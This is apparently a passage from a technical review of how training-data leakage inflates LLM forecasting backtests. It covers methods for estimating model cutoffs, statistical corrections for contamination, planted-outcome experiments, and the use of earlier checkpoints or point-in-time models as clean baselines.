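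Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing forecasts only on data from after the cutoff, or using models trained on text from before a fixed date. Zhang and Stadie agree that questions resolved after the cutoff are clean, but show that comparing them with earlier ones does not measure leakage, because recency also affects the scores. They are more optimistic about correcting an average score, which they think is possible with one suitable outside reference. Even a perfect correction of the average would not recover the forecast for a single question.

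### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Splitting questions by training cutoff is reliable only if the cutoff date is accurate. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and text collected later for fine-tuning may contain newer information. Some developers give no date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff.

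Asking the model what it knows is not reliable either. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o denied knowing about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but gave the correct date when the prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023. The date may have been a good guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible meeting.

An evaluator can estimate the cutoff using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text. Cheng and colleagues developed this method in 2024, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies it to further models. The evaluator collects versions of the same documents from different months and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the estimated cutoff. The method needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial providers do not release. The estimate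 can also be too early, because collections of web text often contain old copies of pages.

Another method is to ask about dated events and look for a drop in accuracy. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They graded each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to search for dates when the average score changed sharply.

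For xAI's Grok-4, the average was about 1.7 until late 2024, when it fell sharply. The drop matched xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, although the cutoff given in the model's own answer was in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The drops may mark the ends of two different stages of training. Refusals make the dates harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events may contain more knowledge of them than its answers show.

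A measured date can be misleading. The average for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues give the model's stated cutoff as July 2024. The earlier date may be a good guide to when the model's knowledge becomes patchy. For a backtest, the evaluator needs a date after which the model has no knowledge of events, so a question from early 2024 would not be safe.

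Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance and the economy, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To each model's monthly accuracy, they fitted a curve that stays at a high level, declines in a straight line, then stays at a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level. To see how much the boundary depended on the particular questions, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples. The last column of the table shows the middle 90% of the resulting boundaries.

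| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
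| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

If GPT-6 Astra's training text ended on April 30, its accuracy should have reached the low level in May. It reached that level in June, and the date barely changed across resamples. GPT-5.6 Sol should have reached the low level in March and also did so in June, but its range includes March. Some facts may also have become public before the month the researchers assigned them to, which would make the measured boundaries too late. The results suggest that both models' training text may include information from after their stated cutoffs, but they don't prove it.

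The boundary also varies with the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for questions about market movements but August 2026 for questions about economics and policy. The later date therefore matters more when testing forecasts about legislation. HindsightBench avoids part of this problem by measuring the cutoff on the forecasting task itself.

Anthropic lists two cutoff dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data. The measured boundary matches the February date, but the training text could still contain the answer to a question that resolved in May 2025. For a clean baseline, the evaluator should use the July date.

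A model may also know an outcome without using it in a forecast. When asked for companies' quarterly earnings, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after its boundary. But when it forecast the same earnings from older information in *FinCutBench*, its errors grew by about as much as those of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model used for comparison. Sol's better recall of the earlier results therefore did not clearly make its forecasts of them more accurate.

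### Fewer usable questions

Because cutoffs are uncertain, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. Starting from the model's release date is safest, since weights that do not change after release cannot contain later outcomes. Both rules leave fewer test questions.

That number is already shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out about seven and a half months after the end of its stated cutoff month, and Haiku 5.5 just over three months after. An evaluator who left a three-month gap after the cutoff and tested Haiku 5.5 on its release day would have had about a week of usable outcomes. Waiting provides more questions, but a newer model may have replaced Haiku 5.5 by then. If providers updated their models continuously, there might be no clean period.

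Forecasting sites cannot easily make up the shortage. Many questions on Manifold are personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?" Evaluators often remove these by requiring a minimum number of human forecasters. But in each month that Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of the questions had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some of these were reasonable questions that closed too quickly to attract attention. A short test period also favours questions about the next few weeks, and success on those may not carry over to questions about the next few years.

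A small sample of later questions can fail to reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on thousands of earlier questions, but its true accuracy on later ones is 60%. With 20 later questions, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a 15-point difference could easily arise by chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues criticize studies that base their main result on earlier data and then use a small later sample as reassurance. They argue that if the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main result.

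### Forecasting before the outcome exists

Live benchmarks avoid having to locate the training cutoff by asking about events that have not happened yet. There is no outcome to leak, even if the model can search the web. The benchmark can also store each answer, so evaluators have a record of the model's forecast for that exact question.

ForecastBench keeps such an archive, and Zhang and Stadie used it to compare new forecasts with recorded ones. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 questions that the same models had answered before the events. On average, the new probabilities were 2.9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 and 2.1 points higher for DeepSeek. Hindsight cannot explain the increases, because both models' training ended before the outcomes existed. Zhang and Stadie attribute them to differences in how the forecasts were obtained. A later rerun may therefore differ from the recorded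 forecast even when no information about the outcome has leaked.

Live questions can still make a poor benchmark. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they examined came from a database of armed conflicts and followed just two templates, both asking whether the number of events in a country will rise above its recent average. The benchmark also compares forecasts on unresolved questions with those of the human crowd. This gives quicker results, but a model with web access could score well by copying the crowd's forecast.

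The main drawback is the time it takes to collect outcomes. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents estimate sixteen US economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out. GPT-5, the best of the four, did about as well as the consensus of professional economists. The test ran for six months, which would produce only about 90 outcomes because fifteen of the indicators appear monthly and one quarterly. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the time the results appeared.

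When agents can search, the timing of each forecast also has to be exact, because an agent that answers slightly too late can look up the outcome. As a check, Zhao and colleagues let an agent continue forecasting for five days after an official release, and its estimates moved to the published figure.

The wait is much shorter when a model is predicting its own performance. With almost no extra work, an evaluator can ask an agent whether its bug fix will pass a set of hidden tests, record the answer, and then run the tests to check it within minutes.

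## Can the effect of knowing the outcome be measured and subtracted?

An evaluator who can't recover a model's forecast for each question might still try to estimate how much knowing the outcomes raised its average score, and subtract that amount. The raw difference between scores before and after the cutoff is the wrong amount to subtract, because recency or easier questions could contribute to it too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs, and that Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when ranked only on a clean subset of 94 questions. Leakage may explain much of these changes, but not necessarily all of them.

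A correction therefore needs information from outside the backtest. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie get it either from a known cutoff date or from a second model that has not seen the outcomes. They also propose a simple model of how a leaked outcome changes a forecast.

### How a partial memory improves the score

Let q be the honest forecast, meaning the one the model would have made using only legitimate information, and let y be the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Zhang and Stadie treat the model's actual forecast p as a blend of the two:

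p = (1 − w)q + wy

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The outcome has no effect on the forecast when w is 0, and the forecast equals the outcome when w is 1.

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(q − y), so leakage shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. If b₀ = (q − y)² is the Brier score of the honest forecast, the leaked forecast scores (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w × (2 − w).

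Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3, the event happens, and w is 0.5. The model then gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.1225, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would give. With a w of 0.3, the model still gets 51% of that improvement. Even a vague memory of the outcome can therefore improve a model's score a great deal.

The saving also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, b₀ is only 0.01, so even a perfect memory saves at most 0.01. Most of the benefit comes from questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong and that its training text covered well, so the share of test questions a model has seen is a poor guide to how much leakage has improved its score.

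The formula is different for tasks that a model either passes or fails, such as fixing a bug. Suppose the model reproduces a memorized solution with probability w and otherwise makes an unaided attempt that succeeds with probability p₀. Its chance of success rises from p₀ to (1 − w)p₀ + w, a gain of w(1 − p₀). This gain is linear in w rather than quadratic, so a model that reproduces the solution half the time gets only half the possible gain.

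The blend assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. That will sometimes be wrong, for example if the training text includes confident reports that a bill was dead, written the day before it passed. The two estimators that follow measure the net effect of helpful and misleading leakage on the average score, and don't rely on the blend.

### The jump at a known cutoff

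If legitimate knowledge fades gradually but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, a sudden worsening of the score at that date is a sign of leakage. The procedure, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity, is as follows:

1. Work out how long before or after the cutoff each question resolved.
2. Keep the questions within a short window, such as 90 days on either side.
3. Subtract the average Brier score before the cutoff from the average after it.

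The result estimates how much leakage improved the score just before the cutoff. The key assumption is that, without leakage, the score would not jump at the cutoff. A change in the mix of questions at that date would violate this assumption, and so would a wrong cutoff date.

Two other problems tend to make the jump too small. Polls published before the cutoff may have made the result of an election held just after it nearly certain, so the model can forecast the result well without any leakage. The training text may also contain few articles about events from the last weeks before the cutoff, so the model may not remember their outcomes. A small jump is therefore weak evidence that a backtest is free of leakage.

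Having a language model write or reword the questions can also remove the jump without removing the exposure. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material could show a very different pattern.

The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff, but a backtest may cover several years. To correct the whole period, an evaluator has to fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on coding problems. The estimated correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve's shape and the period they fitted it to, so they did not use the correction.

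### Comparing the change with a clean model's

The alternative uses a second model, the control, whose training text ended before any of the test questions resolved. The control's score can still change between earlier and later questions, but not because of leakage. The evaluator subtracts that change from the audited model's change. This is called difference-in-differences.

Here is an invented example with Brier scores:

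| | Before the audited model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Control | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The control's results suggest that the later questions were harder by 0.03 for reasons other than leakage. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage, so the audited model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The control is the worse forecaster, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the change in each model's score.

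Subtracting the control's change works if the two models' honest scores would have changed by the same amount on the same mix of questions. A weak control may benefit less than the audited model from background knowledge of the earlier period. The audited model's extra benefit then stays in the estimate and looks like leakage. In Zhang and Stadie's demonstration, the estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither figure was significant. Conversely, a control whose honest score changes more than the audited model's can hide real leakage.

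An evaluator can check whether the two models' scores move together on questions that neither model could have seen, but not on earlier questions, because leakage may already have affected the audited model there.

Suitable controls are also scarce, because a model old enough to be clean is often too weak or outdated to make a good match. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. Small models trained for this purpose avoid the problem. For example, *DatedGPT* (2026) splits the trading signal of the newest model in a series into two parts, the signal of an earlier, clean version and a remainder, then tests whether the remainder helps predict returns.

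### A test with planted outcomes

To test the estimators on a known amount of leakage, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on about 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The text was mostly ordinary encyclopedia text, with some news-style documents about forecasting questions mixed in. One copy's documents stated how the questions had turned out, while the other's covered the same topics at the same length without the outcomes. Both copies gained the same background knowledge, so a difference between their forecasts should come from the outcomes.

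The experiment used 988 questions that had resolved before April 2026, an artificial cutoff. The researchers left out questions that the original model already answered correctly with high confidence. They randomly assigned each remaining question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

For questions with no documents, the difference in Brier score between the copies was −0.003, which is consistent with zero. One document improved the score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The copy without the outcomes also improved on the original model by 0.036 on the topics it had read about. That gain is due to recency, so the experiment included the effect that is usually confused with leakage.

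To test the formula, the researchers estimated w from how far the first copy's probabilities had moved towards the outcomes, then predicted the saving for five groups of questions, from easiest to hardest. They did this for questions with 16 documents and for questions with 64. The prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten cases.

The benefit was concentrated on hard questions, as the formula implies. With 64 documents, it was 0.128 in the hardest fifth and 0.010 in the easiest. But 0.128 was less than predicted, because the weight varied with difficulty, from about 0.5 in the three easiest fifths to 0.16 in the hardest. The model seems to have made less use of the outcomes that its honest forecast rated least likely.

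These results come from one base model with a light form of additional training, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Models trained from scratch provide similar evidence, though without a time dimension. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the Hubble models, whose developers inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training text a known number of times. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

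### Why the jump was twice the true effect

Zhang and Stadie then analysed the two copies as an outside auditor would, looking only for a jump at the artificial cutoff. The copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, while the other showed a jump of 0.012, which was not significant. The method therefore detected the leakage at the right date, and recency alone did not produce a false positive.

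But the true improvement, averaged over the 988 questions, was only 0.024. Most of the discrepancy arose because 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", which made the copy that read them more inclined to answer "no" to every question. Its probability of "yes" was 9 or 10 percentage points lower than the other copy's, even on questions that no document had mentioned.

Before the cutoff, this habit worsened the score by only about 0.003, because only 17–18% of those questions resolved to "yes". After the cutoff, 35.5% did, and the habit worsened the score by 0.028. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it.

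Within the 90-day windows, the 0.052 splits into three parts:

- **0.025** from remembering outcomes.
- **0.015** from the difference in what the habit of saying "no" cost before and after the cutoff.
- **0.012** from the jump that also appeared in the copy without outcomes.

None of these parts is significant by itself, so the split is only approximate. Zhang and Stadie think ordinary training text, which is more varied than their documents, would probably have a smaller side effect of this kind. Still, an auditor who added 0.052 back to the earlier score would have corrected it by about twice the right amount. A jump in a real model shows the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, which may differ from the improvement on the questions the model remembers.

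### Results on deployed models

GPT-5.5 showed the clearest signal in a current forecasting test. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts of past events with forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, that ForecastBench had stored before the outcomes occurred. GPT-5.5's advantage over the stored forecasts was 0.078 larger (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) for events before its December 2025 cutoff than for events after it.

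The jump was similar with a 60-day window (0.087) and a 120-day window (0.061). It was also larger than any jump found at dates without a cutoff. If GPT-5.5's training text had really run to the end of February 2026, there should also have been a jump around March 1, but the estimate there was 0.007 and not significant.

This result calls for caution, partly because only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. Some jumps at dates without a cutoff were also significant, at up to 0.048, so the intervals may understate chance variation. Comparing against MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 instead of the stored forecasts gave only 0.034, which was not significant. Both models have January 2026 cutoffs and could remember many of the same outcomes, which may have cancelled part of the effect. Leakage in GPT-5.5 still seems the most likely explanation, but given the experiment with planted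 outcomes, 0.078 should not be read as the average improvement per question.

The other forecasting tests found no significant leakage. For each one, Zhang and Stadie report a detection limit, the effect size the test would have an 80% chance of finding, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The first four rows use MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls at each model's own cutoff, and the other five use GPT-5 as the control at July 2025.

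| Model | Control | Estimated leakage | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MiniMax and Claude | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax and Claude | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | MiniMax and Claude | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | MiniMax and Claude | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
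| GLM-4.7 | GPT-5 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

The planted outcomes improved the average score by 0.024, about half the lowest limit in the table, so any of these tests would probably have missed leakage of that size. Even the exaggerated jump of 0.052 is below most of the limits.

The Qwen3.5 test could also miss leakage that improved the model's scores equally before and after July 2025. The model's stated cutoff is only "2026", so it may have seen outcomes from both periods. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, probably because GPT-5 overcorrected for them.

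Zhang and Stadie also checked that the approach could find contamination that other researchers had already documented. They used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems dated by the contest in which they appeared. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more at its own. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested. Claude's result became marginal after adjusting for problem difficulty.

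The results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5's result was significant but in the wrong direction, at −11.9 points, because the controls improved more than it did on the later problems. Leakage can't easily explain that, so the assumption that the models' scores would change together without leakage must have failed. If it had failed in the other direction, the result would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

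### Asking for the outcome with only a name and a date

Both estimators infer memory from scores. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan measure memory more directly, using their prompts that contain no news. The model has to answer whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown" if it doesn't recall.

The researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to the three permitted answers before it produces one. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity or LAP, is

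LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A LAP near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Kodak on the day after its 2020 loan announcement, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A high LAP doesn't guarantee that the model is right, so the researchers checked whether the remembered direction matched actual returns. The remembered direction predicted returns on the half of company-days with the higher LAP, but not on the other half.

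The researchers next tested whether this memory affects forecasts. They asked the same model whether each of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good, neutral or bad for the company's share price, and scored the answers 1, 0 or −1. They then estimated how strongly these scores predicted the next day's return at different levels of LAP. When LAP was 0, a score one point higher went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher, compared with 0.30 points when LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the relationship by about 32% of its average size. In a second application, which used companies' calls with investors to predict their capital spending, the figure was 12%.

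So the forecasts were better where the model remembered more, as we would expect if there were leakage. But a model is also more likely to remember days with dramatic news, and headlines on those days may predict the next day's return better even without leakage. The test assumes that LAP is unrelated to such differences between days.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on headlines from 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, and the link with LAP was no longer significant. But LAP was below 0.0001 for every company-day in 2024, so it varied too little for the analysis to have much chance of detecting a link. The check confirms that the model had no memory of those days, but it is only weak evidence against the alternative explanation.

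A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown no sign of leakage here. A one-step increase in the forecast was associated with a return 0.44 points higher in 2024 and 0.21 points higher in the earlier period.

LAP can also reveal a weakness in the search for a jump at the cutoff. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a set of slides on the same work, reports that the average LAP for headlines fell from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and zero in 2024. Nearly all of that fall came before the cutoff, although the slides describe it as a collapse at the cutoff. An evaluator who compared the 90 days before the cutoff with the 90 days after it would therefore be using two periods from which the model had memorized little. The jump could be close to zero even if leakage had greatly improved the forecasts for 2020.

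The test needs the model's word probabilities, though an evaluator can approximate them by asking the question many times. It shows whether memory affects the forecasts but not by how much, so it doesn't provide an amount to subtract. When it finds contamination, the researchers recommend using only data from after the cutoff. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) extends this idea by building a portfolio entirely from what a model remembers about currency returns, then using that portfolio's performance to control for leakage in the model's forecasts. This too is an adjustment to overall performance.

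### From a corrected average to a single forecast

The blend formula might seem to offer a way back to the honest forecast for one question. Rearranging it gives

q = (p − wy)/(1 − w).

In the bill example, the bill passed, so y is 1, and the present model gives it a 97% chance. If w is 0.9, the honest forecast q was 70%, which is the training counterfactual in that example. If w is 0.8, q was 85%, and if w is 0.95, it was 40%. When a model remembers an outcome well, a small error in w produces a large error in q. At w = 1, q can't be recovered at all, because the present model's forecast no longer depends on it.

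The backtest does not reveal w for a particular question. An average value is not good enough, since w ranged from 0.16 to about 0.5 in the experiment with planted outcomes, even among questions with the same number of documents. LAP can't be used to estimate w because it measures whether the model commits to an answer when asked directly, not how far the memory moves a forecast. The two can differ, as they seemed to for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose better recall of company earnings did not clearly improve its forecasts of them.

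Attempts to identify individual contaminated forecasts have had little success. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used membership inference, which uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether a given text was in its training data. The method was applied to share-price prompts in seven small models to determine which of them had a given date in their training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the unadjusted results reached 0.99. But different models produce scores in different ranges, and the method had mostly been telling the models apart. After an adjustment for this, the results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

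Roy and colleagues also tried to filter out the contaminated forecasts before trading on them. No filter did better than using every forecast after trading costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter. An earlier version of the paper reported a large benefit, but they withdrew that claim after finding errors in their analysis. This study gives little support for correcting forecasts one at a time, though memorization may be easier to detect in larger models.

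A corrected average can be useful for comparing models or deciding how far to trust a backtest. But the correction doesn't change the individual forecasts, so it can't show which outcomes would have surprised the model. In the experiment with planted outcomes, the copy trained without them gave a separate forecast for every question. Zhang and Stadie could train that copy because they had planted the outcomes and knew exactly which sentences to leave out.

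## Can an earlier version of the model stand in for the present one?

An evaluator who can't train a copy of the model without the outcome may be able to find an existing model that never learned it. This could be a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), a release the developer published before the event, or a point-in-time model, which researchers train only on text from before a fixed day. If somebody stored a forecast before the event, the evaluator may not need to run a model at all. All four options also differ from the present model in other ways.

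| Earlier version | Could it contain the outcome? | What else may differ from the present model |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Often, because developers usually shuffle the training text | Less training, and none of the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions |
| Previous release | No, if it came out before the event | Different training data and methods, less skill, no knowledge of recent months |
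| Point-in-time model | Only through misdated text | Much smaller, with simpler later training |
| Recorded forecast | No | Possibly a different model, with different information |

### Halfway through training is not an earlier date

Shuffling mixes pages from 2020 and 2024 together from the start of training. A checkpoint saved halfway through has therefore read about half of the text from every period, not everything up to some earlier day. Suppose n articles about the bill's passage are scattered at random through the training text. The chance that a checkpoint has read none of them after a fraction f of the training is

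(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 20 articles reporting the outcome are spread randomly through the training data, a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through training has a 12% chance of predating them all. At the halfway point, the chance is about one in a million.

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text each. They shuffled the first model's pages, which were collected from 2020 to 2024, and put the second model's pages, from 2018 to 2025, in date order. They then tested eight checkpoints from each model on facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year.

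The checkpoints trained on shuffled text all did well and badly on nearly the same years, including one saved about an eighth of the way through training. Each checkpoint trained in date order did best on the year just before its text ended. The shuffled model also did little better than guessing on facts from 2024, although it had trained on pages from that year. A shuffled checkpoint that does poorly on questions about a recent outcome may therefore still have trained on text that reported it.

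Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found a similar contrast in much smaller models trained on invented biographies of people who changed jobs and cities between 2000 and 2024. The shuffled model answered questions about every year well before finishing its first pass through the text. The date-ordered model did well on the years it had just read and poorly on the others, and this pattern repeated in each of five passes. Only its first-pass checkpoints correspond to a real date, because in later passes the model had already read about 2024, even while it was rereading about 2005.

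### When a checkpoint does work

A checkpoint can serve as a clean baseline if the developer fed in the text in date order and the evaluator knows the date where that text stopped. The evaluator also needs to check the final steps of training. Fabre and colleagues finished each checkpoint with a short extra phase of training in smaller and smaller steps. In one test, they finished the 2021 checkpoint on text from 2024, which raised its score on general language tests from 71.7% to 73.2%. That version would be unsafe for a question about 2023, even though most of its training used text from no later than 2021.

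Date order also makes the earliest checkpoints the least trained. The 2018 checkpoint had been trained on 315 billion tokens, an eighth of the total. The date-ordered model scored lower than the shuffled one on general tests for much of training and caught up only in the final third. It also needed about 400 billion tokens to learn to answer multiple-choice questions reliably by letter, while the shuffled model needed 200 billion. A poor forecast from an early checkpoint may therefore be due more to the answer format than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

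The other favourable case is when the model learned the outcome in a known later stage of training. If a developer trains a finished model further on news from May, the copy from before that stage has not read about a vote held in May, regardless of the order of the earlier text. But it has not read the rest of May's news either, and that can matter a good deal. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted outcomes, background documents alone improved the forecasts nearly as much as stating the outcome in 16 documents.

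More training doesn't improve all answers equally. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used published checkpoints of six open models, including Pythia and OLMo, to see when the models learned to answer different test questions. They sorted the questions by how much the likelihood of each question and its answer varied across eight models trained on web pages from different years. Early in training, accuracy was about the same on the stable and the variable questions. By the end, it was 7.3 points higher on the variable ones, after adjusting for guessing. Part of this gap comes from differences in difficulty, and the gap was small on some tests. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator can't turn an early checkpoint's forecasts into the finished model's by applying the same correction to all of them.

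None of these experiments compared a checkpoint's forecasts with forecasts stored before the events. The evidence is about checkpoints' factual knowledge, so it only indirectly supports using one to recover a pre-outcome prediction.

### Previous releases

Commercial developers rarely publish checkpoints, so the usual substitute for a commercial model is its predecessor. If the predecessor came out in March and its weights haven't changed, it can't have learned the result of a vote in May. Zhang and Stadie relied on this when they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made before the events.

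Any difference between the two models' forecasts is hard to explain. In the bill example, the older model gave 55%, while the present model would have given 70% had it never learned the outcome. The extra 15 points could come from better judgement, more recent news or a different way of turning the same evidence into a number. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that models do steadily worse on text the further its date is from that of their training text, even when there is no particular outcome to know. The drop is larger when the test text is newer than the training text than when it is older. An older release is therefore at a general disadvantage on recent questions.

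An evaluator can make up for some of the news the older model is missing by adding dated articles to its prompt, ideally from a frozen archive like the one in *HINDCAST*. However, the articles don't give the older model the newer model's skill.

Research on numerical forecasting shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of later data. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tests families of pretrained forecasting models with a separate version for each year. When the training data extended past the forecast date, the average US forecast was worse by 5.65 percentage points on a scale that compares forecasts with a simple historical average. Later data alone should not have made the forecasts worse. Each year's version comes from a separate training run, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one forecaster with another. The same applies to comparisons between two releases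 of a language model.

### Models trained only on older text

*Time Machine GPT* (2024) explains that training a modern model further on old newspapers doesn't remove what the model learned from later text. The paper's alternative is to train new models from scratch on text from before each cutoff. The resulting family, TiMaGPT, consists of twelve models the size of the smallest GPT-2, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar project for Polish.

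An approach that needs less compute is to train one model on early text, then continue training it on each later year's text, saving a checkpoint each time. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach for ChronoGPT, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) used it for the larger PIT-4B. The models in *DatedGPT*, by contrast, are separate, and each had the same amount of training.

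| Family | Parameters | Yearly cutoffs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Size of GPT-2 small | 2011–2022 | Each model from scratch |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 1999–2024 | One model, continued each year |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | Each model from scratch |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | One model, continued each year |

DatedGPT sorts web pages by the day a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't describe anything that happened after 2015, so an error in the date doesn't let in knowledge of later events.

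Teaching the models to follow instructions was a greater risk, because people or modern AI models usually write the example answers. DatedGPT's examples came from a modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's documents. It could use only content from the source document and a fixed list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns, and a program rejected pairs that broke this rule. This keeps later facts out of the text, but hindsight could still have influenced what the questions were about, since modern models also selected the documents.

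To check the cutoffs, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the words of company news headlines from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's predictions became steadily worse for headlines after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that the models were not trained on large amounts of later news. A few misdated pages about a single event in the training data could still go undetected in an average over many headlines.

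### How much did seeing the outcome period help?

The researchers then used 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the benefit of hindsight. A DatedGPT model rated each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the model's cutoff was in the year before the headline, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points.

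They also estimated how much the 2024 model's rating, b, added to the clean model's, f:

return = β₁f + β₂(b − f) + other terms.

A one-standard-deviation increase in b − f was associated with a return 0.264 points higher, which *DatedGPT* treats as the premium from hindsight. Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain it, because the average benchmark scores reported for the model family range only from 39.4 to 41.8.

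Another weakness of the estimate is that some of the 0.264 may have nothing to do with hindsight. The first two terms can be rearranged as (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ measures whether the 2024 model's rating helps to predict returns when the clean model's rating is already in the equation. A second imperfect rating often helps, even if it comes from a model with no knowledge of the future. Repeating the calculation with two clean models from different years would show how much of the 0.264 comes from this effect.

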